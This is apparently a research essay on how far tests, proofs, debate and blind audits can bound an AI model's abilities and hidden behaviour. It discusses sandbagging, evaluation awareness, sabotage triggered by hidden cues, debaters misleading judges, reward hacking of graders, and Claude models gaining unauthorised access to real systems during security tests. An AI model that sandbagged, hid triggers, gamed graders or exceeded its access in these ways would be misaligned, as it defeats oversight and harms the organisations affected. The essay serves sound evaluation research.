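*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with recent models, using 89 programming tasks and a second version of each with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the modified tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so these drops are an upper estimate of what familiarity contributed.

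Qin and colleagues also found more direct evidence. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and sets no limits on how high or low each voice may go. When they prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could guess conventional vocal ranges, so this example alone is weak. An experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, which Qin and colleagues cite, is harder to explain away. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the same Kimi model kept following the old rule.

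Some models recite whole tests. Qin and colleagues gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a few solved examples and one question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". Its average over 20 tests was 85.2%, the highest of four models. When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for questions a model had recited, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. This penalty is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those questions anyway. A model that recites nothing may still have memorised answers, since the method detects only what the model happens to write.

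### Running a fresh test

With a fresh test, the evaluator doesn't have to find out what the model has memorised. The developer fixes the model first, and the evaluator then draws the questions. The developer can publish a hash of the model's files before the draw, so that anyone with access to the files can later check that they haven't changed. The evaluator also has to fix the instructions and tools that the model will use, and prevent it from getting the answers during the test.

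Evaluators can draw questions from a large secret pool or write new ones. If a developer has obtained 5,000 questions from a pool of 100,000, those questions will make up 5% of a random draw on average. Knowing their answers can raise the expected score by at most 5 percentage points. The size of the pool has the same role as the number of possible salts for a hash function.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) concludes from its review of earlier research that recent publication alone doesn't make a test clean. A question written last week may closely copy an old one. Regular updates are also hard to sustain. LiveCodeBench Pro, which collects problems from programming contests, published new sets every quarter but stopped after the one for July to September 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live were still adding tasks in autumn 2026.

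With 500 fresh questions and a score near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about ±4.4 points. For a score near 90%, it is ±2.6 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions. This formula is an approximation, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a proven 95% margin of ±6.1 points for 500 questions, whatever the model's true accuracy. This guarantee is uniform because it covers every model fixed before the questions are drawn, including one that has memorised every test ever published.

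Both margins assume that the evaluator draws the questions independently. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well may do well on all of that project's tasks. The margin for programming in general would then be wider than the one the formula gives. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about adaptive questions when the data are correlated.

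Next, the evaluator has to limit what developers learn from the test. Suppose a developer submits ten models, all fixed before any results come back. The proven margin that covers all ten is ±7.7 points. If the developer instead submits them one at a time and learns only whether each passed, it could have submitted at most 1,023 different models, one for each possible series of earlier results. The margin must cover all of them, so it rises to ±10.3 points. If the evaluator reports exact scores, each result can take 501 values and the margin rises to ±24 points. These are worst-case limits, and an honest developer would probably do much less damage, but they are still a reason for evaluators to collect submissions in batches and report coarse results. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that someone who knows the number of rounds in advance can calculate a limit on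 the error before starting.

The evaluator should never tell developers which questions a model got right. For yes-or-no questions, one such report reveals the entire answer key.

After the test, the evaluator retires the questions. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer may have a record of every question, and later models could learn from it. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a test of grammar and translation, says contamination "cannot be undone". The test's questions are kept private, and only the scores and a few sample questions are published. Private questions can stay in use for longer, but outsiders can't check them for faults. Publishing the questions once they are retired allows those checks without spoiling the next test.

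A new set may also be easier or harder than the last one. The evaluator can check this by running an old model, fixed before either set existed, on both. If that model scores 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, a newer model's 8-point drop between them is not evidence that it had memorised the old set.

### What a fresh test leaves open

The margin applies to questions from the same source, presented in the same way. It doesn't show how a model behaves when it has no reason to think it is being tested. New questions often keep a familiar format, and a model that recognises the format can distinguish tests from ordinary use. It could behave well on every new test and differently afterwards, or deliberately underperform on the test.

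An evaluator can check for obvious clues that a question is a test by having another program try to tell test questions from real requests. If the program succeeds, the model under test probably could too. Even if the program fails, the model may detect a clue it missed, just as a forecast can pass a chosen class of tests and fail one outside it.

Practice on similar questions can also raise a score. A developer who trains a model on thousands of contest problems hasn't leaked next month's contest, and the model's score on that contest will be accurate. But the score may be a poor predictor of how well the model does other kinds of programming, as the drops on the 89 modified tasks suggest.

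Finally, the score depends on how the evaluator marks the answers. Experts have had less time to find faults in fresh questions, and even the reviewed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had many. Even when automated tests mark answers correctly, they may miss what matters to users. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that people who maintain software projects would have rejected many of the changes that passed automated marking.

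## Accepting only answers that can be checked

A model that scores 90% on a fresh test gets one question in ten wrong, and the evaluator can't tell from the score which answers are wrong. For some kinds of question, the evaluator can check every answer and accept only those that pass. If the check is good, memorising hard facts doesn't help the model get a false answer accepted, even if it has memorised far more of them than the evaluator knows.

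Computer scientists call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover and chooses some of the questions at random. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can make the verifier accept a false claim with probability greater than ε, a small number that the evaluator knows in advance.

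Soundness is a uniform guarantee that can hold even when the prover has unlimited computing time and advice. As in the exam with the late draw, it works because the verifier makes its random choices after the prover has committed to a claim.

### Checking a product without recalculating it

Suppose a model multiplies two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the product C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way would take a trillion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977. The verifier tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of 10,000 zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The check takes at most 300 million multiplications.

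If C is wrong, the table of errors D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row. In row i, the result is d × rⱼ plus a sum that depends only on the other coin tosses. That sum can't cancel both d × 0 and d × 1, so whatever the other tosses give, at least one result of the j-th toss exposes the error. The check therefore misses it with probability at most 1/2.

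With 20 independent lists, the chance of missing the error is at most 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The 20 checks together take less than 1% of the work of repeating the multiplication. The proof covers every wrong table C, so this bound holds however the model produced C.

The verifier has to draw new lists after receiving C, just as a salt has to come after the attacker's preparation. Suppose the verifier instead reuses the same 20 lists for every product. Each column then has a fixed pattern of 20 tosses. There are about 50 million pairs of columns and about a million possible patterns, so around 48 pairs probably share a pattern. A prover who knows one such pair can pick any row of C, add 1 to the entry in one column and subtract 1 from the entry in the other, and the two errors will cancel in all 20 checks. Storing the two column numbers takes only 28 bits.

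Fresh lists also remove the problem of repeated attempts, which made test scores hard to guarantee, because a failed attempt reveals nothing about the next lists. If a model submits a thousand false products, adapting each one to the earlier results, the chance that any passes is at most about one in a thousand. Twenty more checks per product would cut this to about one in a billion.

Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. This includes working out who can force a win in many board games, even when nobody could write out the full winning strategy. But an honest prover may need enormous computation to answer the verifier's questions, and the claim has to be mathematically precise.

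### Proofs that a computer checks

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask random questions. If the axioms are sound, a false statement has no valid proof for an adversary to memorise. A model may well have memorised the proof of a true theorem, but the theorem is still true. Leaked answers can ruin a benchmark as a measure of skill, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, but they can't make a proof checker accept a false statement.

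On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. A sign error that breaks an argument also stops a Lean proof of it from compiling, so writing Lean code for these results would have exposed the problem before publication.

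Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. The Lean version leaves out "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody can prove it. A more dangerous mistake is to include a condition that nothing can satisfy. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem.

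The code may also prove less than the paper does. Of 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume, wrongly, that the code proves the full conjecture.

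Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file containing the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines define the terms in the statement, including the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that they are right is the existence of the proof, because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

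Someone also has to run the checker, which can require a large machine. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the first outside attempt to compile it ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An evaluator should run unfamiliar code in isolation, since AI-generated code could in principle delete files. The evaluator should also have Lean list the axioms the proof uses, in case the author has added one. Lean has had a bug that affected soundness, so it is worth checking important proofs with a second, independently written program.

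At the time of the post, nobody had systematically made these checks on the OpenAI release, although according to Xena there was no reason to expect failures. Once the checks are made, a person only has to read the statement and its definitions. These can run to thousands of lines, but reading them is much less work than following the proof, and the reader doesn't need to be able to find a proof.

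### Flaws that neither debater can find

Most claims that matter to people have no formal proof. A model's argument that a drug works, or that a large program is safe to install, may be too long for anyone to check. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate such claims in front of a human judge.

The idea works well for long calculations. Suppose one debater gives a false result for a calculation of a million steps, and its opponent has run the same calculation. The first debater states what the computer's memory held at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains an error. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex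 tasks need very few human judgments.

But the opponent has to be able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the difficulty with an example from Beth Barnes. A debater claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two primes too large for either debater to find. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

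The factor is a hard fact, but here it would help the honest side, because an opponent with the factor hard-coded would choose the right range every time. So for every false argument of this kind, there is a program that refutes it. Promising that such an opponent exists is of little use, though, because the evaluator may have no way to find it.

An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This loses the main advantage of debate, that the debaters can go straight to the disputed part.

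### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the opponent's task. One model, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer directly.

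At each level, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. The estimator is in error when its probability for a claim doesn't fit its probabilities for the claim's parts or, at the last level, the human answer.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for the original claim to hold, and one is false but neither model can identify it. The estimator estimates that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which makes the original claim certainly false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the estimates are wrong by only 1 point. The prover can't point to a large error, so it earns very little.

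An honest prover with ten true subclaims could get the same reply. The estimator would be completely wrong about the original claim but only slightly wrong about each part. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, because if one answer chosen at random is wrong, each answer has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong.

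Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one must discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour. Each favourable study therefore has to be wrong with probability 1/4, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

The main theorem compares the rewards of honest and dishonest provers. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover that always answers correctly can earn an average reward of at least 1/4⁴, or 1/256. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that answers 70% of questions correctly earns at most 0.7/256 plus a small term that shrinks as the estimator grows. Training on this reward should therefore push the prover towards correct answers.

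A second theorem describes the end of training, when each prover faces the estimator that does best against it and has chosen its strategy to allow for this. In the same example, the prover then answers more than 95% of questions correctly, provided two assumptions hold for all but about one question in 25,600. The assumptions are that the argument is stable and that some available prover can answer every subclaim its argument uses. The limit on what a dishonest prover earns doesn't depend on either assumption. When one of them fails, usually a true claim goes unrewarded. Both theorems also assume that the human answers at the last level are correct.

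The estimator is the weak point because the bound on its size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, this factor is already about a billion.

The exponent is 3q, so each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by eight. The proof builds the estimator through repeated corrections, much as Dwork and colleagues built survival forecasts that pass a chosen set of tests. But each correction uses the true answers to the subclaims, which could take exponentially long to compute, so nobody can run this construction. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, with the results of the corrections hard-coded, but the evaluator has to hope that training finds one as good.

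The first version of the main theorem also contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

### One strategy against every prover

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that does well against it on average over many questions, but the right estimator may depend on the prover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which a single strategy for the opponent works against every prover, on each individual question.

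The prover again divides its claim into subclaims, but now it also says which are true. The opponent can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers on a question support its claim, when in fact most don't. It must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Even without knowing which ones, the opponent can pick a paper at random from the two thirds and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If the prover had instead listed 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single lie could have decided the majority, and the opponent might have had to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the opponent reject such an argument without checking any of the papers.

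If the opponent has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false subclaim at each of five levels, one debate leads the judge to a false statement with probability at least 1/1,024. Running about 4,700 debates catches a lying prover with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. As in Freivalds' test, the opponent makes its random choices after the prover has committed to its answers, so memorised facts don't help the prover.

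Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Checking a fragile argument therefore takes a lot of work under any such protocol, and many mathematical proofs are fragile because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

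### Debates about a story the judge can't read

These theorems assume that the judge answers the final question correctly. Experiments can show how well real judges do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question and the two answers but not the story, which gave the debaters an advantage. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

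Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single adviser and 88% after a debate. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Language-model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time under the same three conditions. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

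Because a program verified quotations, a debater could choose a misleading passage but couldn't pass off an invented one as verified. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. This suggests that part of the gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

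*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also hid the story from the judge, and used this setup to develop debating strategies. Other recent experiments let the judge see the whole problem, and their results are less consistent.

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic assess the solution, and a weaker model judge it. They tried five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over using the solver's output alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges did less checking of their own when given a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, an evaluator can test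 whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge still checks as much on its own.

Training puts more pressure on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

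But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them.

People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics and led about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much above the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. A single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges,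 GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Groups of human judges did better, reaching 65.3% when their votes were weighted by confidence. When groups of similar AI judges discussed the question, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it.

Debate also seems to reduce the effect of a confident but mistaken adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), such advisers sharply reduced the accuracy of AI judges on claims about Covid and climate. Debates were more robust, but results still depended on who spoke first and how strong the models were.

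Each of these percentages is an average over the debaters that the researchers tried, so none of them is a soundness bound. The long-winded critic shows that training can produce a debater that is much better at misleading the judge. An evaluator who wants to use the theorems has to show that judges are reliable on the final questions, even when a debater has picked those questions to exploit the judges' mistakes.

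### When nobody can check the answer

Debate needs at least one question that a person can answer. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described a problem in which the person can't check the answer at all. ARC called it eliciting latent knowledge.

In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owner watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the owner's screen would still look normal. The system predicts events in the vault in great detail, so its internal calculations may represent the theft. The owner wants it to report what those calculations represent, even when the screen shows nothing wrong.

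One approach is to train a second program, called a reporter, to read the system's internal calculations and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers for situations they understand. But at least two reporters could fit all of these examples: one that translates the information in those calculations, and one that answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the screen. Their answers differ only when the screen would fool the person, and people can't knowingly supply correct answers for those cases.

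Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help. The bank's bounds assumed that future payments would come from the same source as the sample, but here the sample is missing the cases that matter. The owner is more like Lin's observer with the hidden white raven, who sees the same thing in both possible worlds. Preferring the simpler reporter would help if that were the translator, but ARC saw no guarantee that it would be. A program that predicts a person's beliefs might be shorter than one that translates an unfamiliar way of representing the world.

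ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case. It rejected a proposal if someone could describe a plausible situation in which training would produce the wrong reporter. No method published by 2025 met this standard.

Researchers had more success with versions of the problem where they knew the right answers. In 2022, without using labelled examples, Collin Burns and colleagues found patterns in language models' internal activity that often separated true statements from false ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues later trained models to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appeared in the question, and could still recover many of the right answers from the models' internal activity. In both cases the researchers could score the recovered answers, which the owner of the vault can't do. ARC turned to the more basic problem of explaining a neural network's behaviour mathematically. Such an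 explanation might reveal when a network produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason.

### True answers and complete answers

Even a perfect check applies only to the claims a prover makes. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for every weakness it can find in a cipher, and the model returns two attacks. The evaluator runs them and both recover keys, so both are real. If the model has found a third attack and left it out, checking the first two won't reveal it. Completeness doesn't help either, because it guarantees only that an honest prover can convince the verifier, and a prover may not try.

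Sometimes a prover can show that a list is complete. If a model lists the prime factors of a number, the evaluator can test that each is prime and multiply them together, and a missing factor would make the product too small. This works because the claim is about the number. Checking the attacks a model has provided does not prove that it has no others, because that claim is about the model.

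## Stating what a model might be holding back

A model that finds three attacks on a cipher and reports only two can do more than the evaluator has seen. Evaluators would like to promise that a model has no hidden abilities or habits, for example that it can't break into a company's network or that it never sabotages the code it writes. Tests provide much weaker evidence for these promises than for claims about what a model can do.

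### What a failed test leaves open

A model can solve a problem if it succeeds with at least one prompt, meaning the text and files that someone gives it. One success proves that it can, provided the evaluator can check the answer and the model hadn't already seen it. Proving that it can't would require showing that it fails with every prompt. Even a thousand failures don't show this, because the next prompt might contain a cue that makes the model succeed.

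The second claim, taken literally, is nearly always false. If a problem has a written solution, one of the possible prompts contains it, and a model that can copy text will pass. This is the same problem as the ten-digit code, except that the hard fact is stored in the prompt instead of the program. An evaluator who wants to say what a model can't do therefore has to limit who writes the prompts and what those people know.

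Success on a task sets a lower bound on the model's ability. To set an upper bound, the evaluator needs tasks the model fails and a reason to think it would still fail them with better prompts, tools or training.

Tasks hard enough to show a model's limits are becoming scarce. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment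 of Model 2, a stronger unreleased model. The company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Even when a task is hard enough, a failure can misrepresent a model's ability. Mythos Preview gave up on AES until a researcher encouraged it. A model might also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A failed test looks the same whether the model gave up, sandbagged or lacked the ability.

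### Three thousand clean trials

For habits such as sabotage, an evaluator can at least put a number on a clean record. Suppose the evaluator draws 3,000 coding requests at random from a model's ordinary work, checks every response, and finds no sabotage. If the model sabotages a fraction p of such requests, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

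p ≈ ln 20 / 3,000 ≈ 0.1%.

An evaluator who sees 3,000 clean responses in 3,000 trials can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one evaluator in twenty would see this result. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, divided by the number of trials.

This limit is much tighter than the margins for test scores. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality would only show that the rate is below 2.2%, because it also covers scores near 50%, which vary far more from sample to sample. This limit also shrinks faster than those margins, since halving it takes twice as many trials instead of four times as many.

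But 0.1% may still be too high, because a model that handles a million requests a day could commit up to 1,000 acts of sabotage daily at that rate. To lower the limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials. A single bad response among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. If the evaluator checks the same responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, finds none, and wants all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each limit rises to about 0.2%.

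The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise sabotage when they see it. If they notice only half of it, the limit doubles.

### Hidden cues

The 0.1% limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as the 3,000. Suppose the model writes sabotaged code only when a request contains a particular random 40-bit string, which can be written as eight characters from a 32-character alphabet. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings. If each trial contains one of them at random, the chance that the right one appears in a million trials is about one in a million. For an even chance of seeing it, the evaluator would need about 760 billion trials, which would take 24 years at a thousand a second.

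The limit would still hold, because random requests almost never contain the cue. But someone who knows the cue can trigger the sabotage every time. The cue is a hard fact, and this time the evaluator doesn't know it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of hidden behaviour escape every efficient test.

Random sampling works much better for cues that ordinary users include in their requests by accident. If a cue appears in one request in 500, the chance that 3,000 random requests all lack it is about 0.25%, so an evaluator who samples real requests will probably see the behaviour the cue triggers.

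The hardest cues to rule out are those that tests can't contain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model's calculations serve ends that a reasonable person who fully understood them would reject. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the narrow circumstance could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested. Such a model would pass three billion trials as easily as 3,000. METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, in March, also concerned evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, which might have weakened Anthropic's evidence that its model was well behaved.

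An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by checking the model's past responses to real users instead of sending it the same requests again. There was no test for the model to recognise when it gave those responses. But such records cover only past use, and someone has to search all of them.

### A search that missed a case

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work).

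According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agent that the company used to search for relevant transcripts missed a group in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found in it a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

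Finding all four incidents is weak evidence about what the search might have missed. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that catches only 47% would still find all four about one time in twenty. They weren't a random sample, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic also already knew about them when it designed the wider search, so an incident of a different kind could be much harder to find.

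### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well a search works by hiding something for it to find. In a blind audit, one team trains a trait into a model, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the trait is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the mistakes of the automated graders used in training. Four teams investigated it. The three with access to the model's internal workings and training data all discovered the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The teams had only this one model to investigate, so the exercise couldn't show how often they would have suspected a harmless one.

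*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder test with ten models, some of which underperformed on purpose. One team of investigators, the blue team, could question the models, examine their internal activity and train them further, but couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Measurements of internal activity looked more promising than conversation, but they could also be wrong.

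Even a perfect result on ten models would have left a lot of uncertainty. Suppose five of them sandbag and the investigators classify all ten correctly. Someone guessing independently about each model would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the investigators have clearly learned something. But a method that detects only 55% of sandbagging models would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Similarly, if the investigators raise no false alarms on the five honest models, they can conclude only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 45%.

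The investigators can't repeat the exercise to get better figures, because once they know which models were sandbagging, they are no longer blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore presents its results as lessons about how methods fail, and offers no quantitative guarantee. Some methods worked well when researchers retried them knowing the answers, but this isn't strong evidence that they would have worked in a blind audit.

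Automated investigators could help, because a program can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers built an AI agent that found the hidden aim from the four-team exercise in about 13% of its attempts. When another program combined the findings of many attempts, the rate rose to 42%. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten will be right. But the evaluator then has to work out which of the ten reports to believe, just as someone with all ten billion one-line programs has to work out which one is right.

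### Training a model to show what it can do

An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do may only need to bring out the ability, without finding out whether the model is sandbagging. In the ten-model exercise, changing the prompts didn't reliably bring out hidden abilities. Further training did, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance.

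The demonstration didn't contain the answers to the rest of the test, so it can't have taught them to the models. The models must have had most of the ability already. However, the same training raised the scores of some honest models, perhaps because it showed them the right format or made them try harder. An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

This ambiguity matters less for an upper bound on ability, because the evaluator can report the highest score that any method produced, whatever the reason for the lower ones. But training the model on thousands of worked solutions may teach it a new ability. The upper bound then covers what the model could do after similar training, which may be more than most users could get from it.

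The method depends on having good demonstrations. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when given a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Training by trial and error often worked too when they had only a way to score answers. They warned that the approach could be unreliable if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of the people writing the demonstrations. For example, an evaluator can't demonstrate an attack on a cipher if nobody knows one.

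### Cases like the planted ones

A detection rate measured on planted traits applies to real ones only if they are about as easy to find. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden trait, and an audit catches 90% of planted traits with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If real traits are equally easy to find, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.11%. If the audit catches only 20% of real traits, a clean result lowers it only to about 0.89%.

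False alarms are a problem even in the favourable case. Among 10,000 such models, the audit would flag 90 of the 100 with the trait and 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only about one flagged model in 12 would have the trait, so the evaluator would need another way to confirm each finding.

Evaluators have good reason to expect real traits to differ from planted ones. The team that plants a trait has to think of it first, and usually adds it through a short period of extra training. A trait that developed over months of ordinary training might leave different traces inside the model, or be one that nobody had thought to plant. Testing more models with the same kind of planted trait would give a more precise detection rate for that kind, but wouldn't show how well the rate applies to other kinds.

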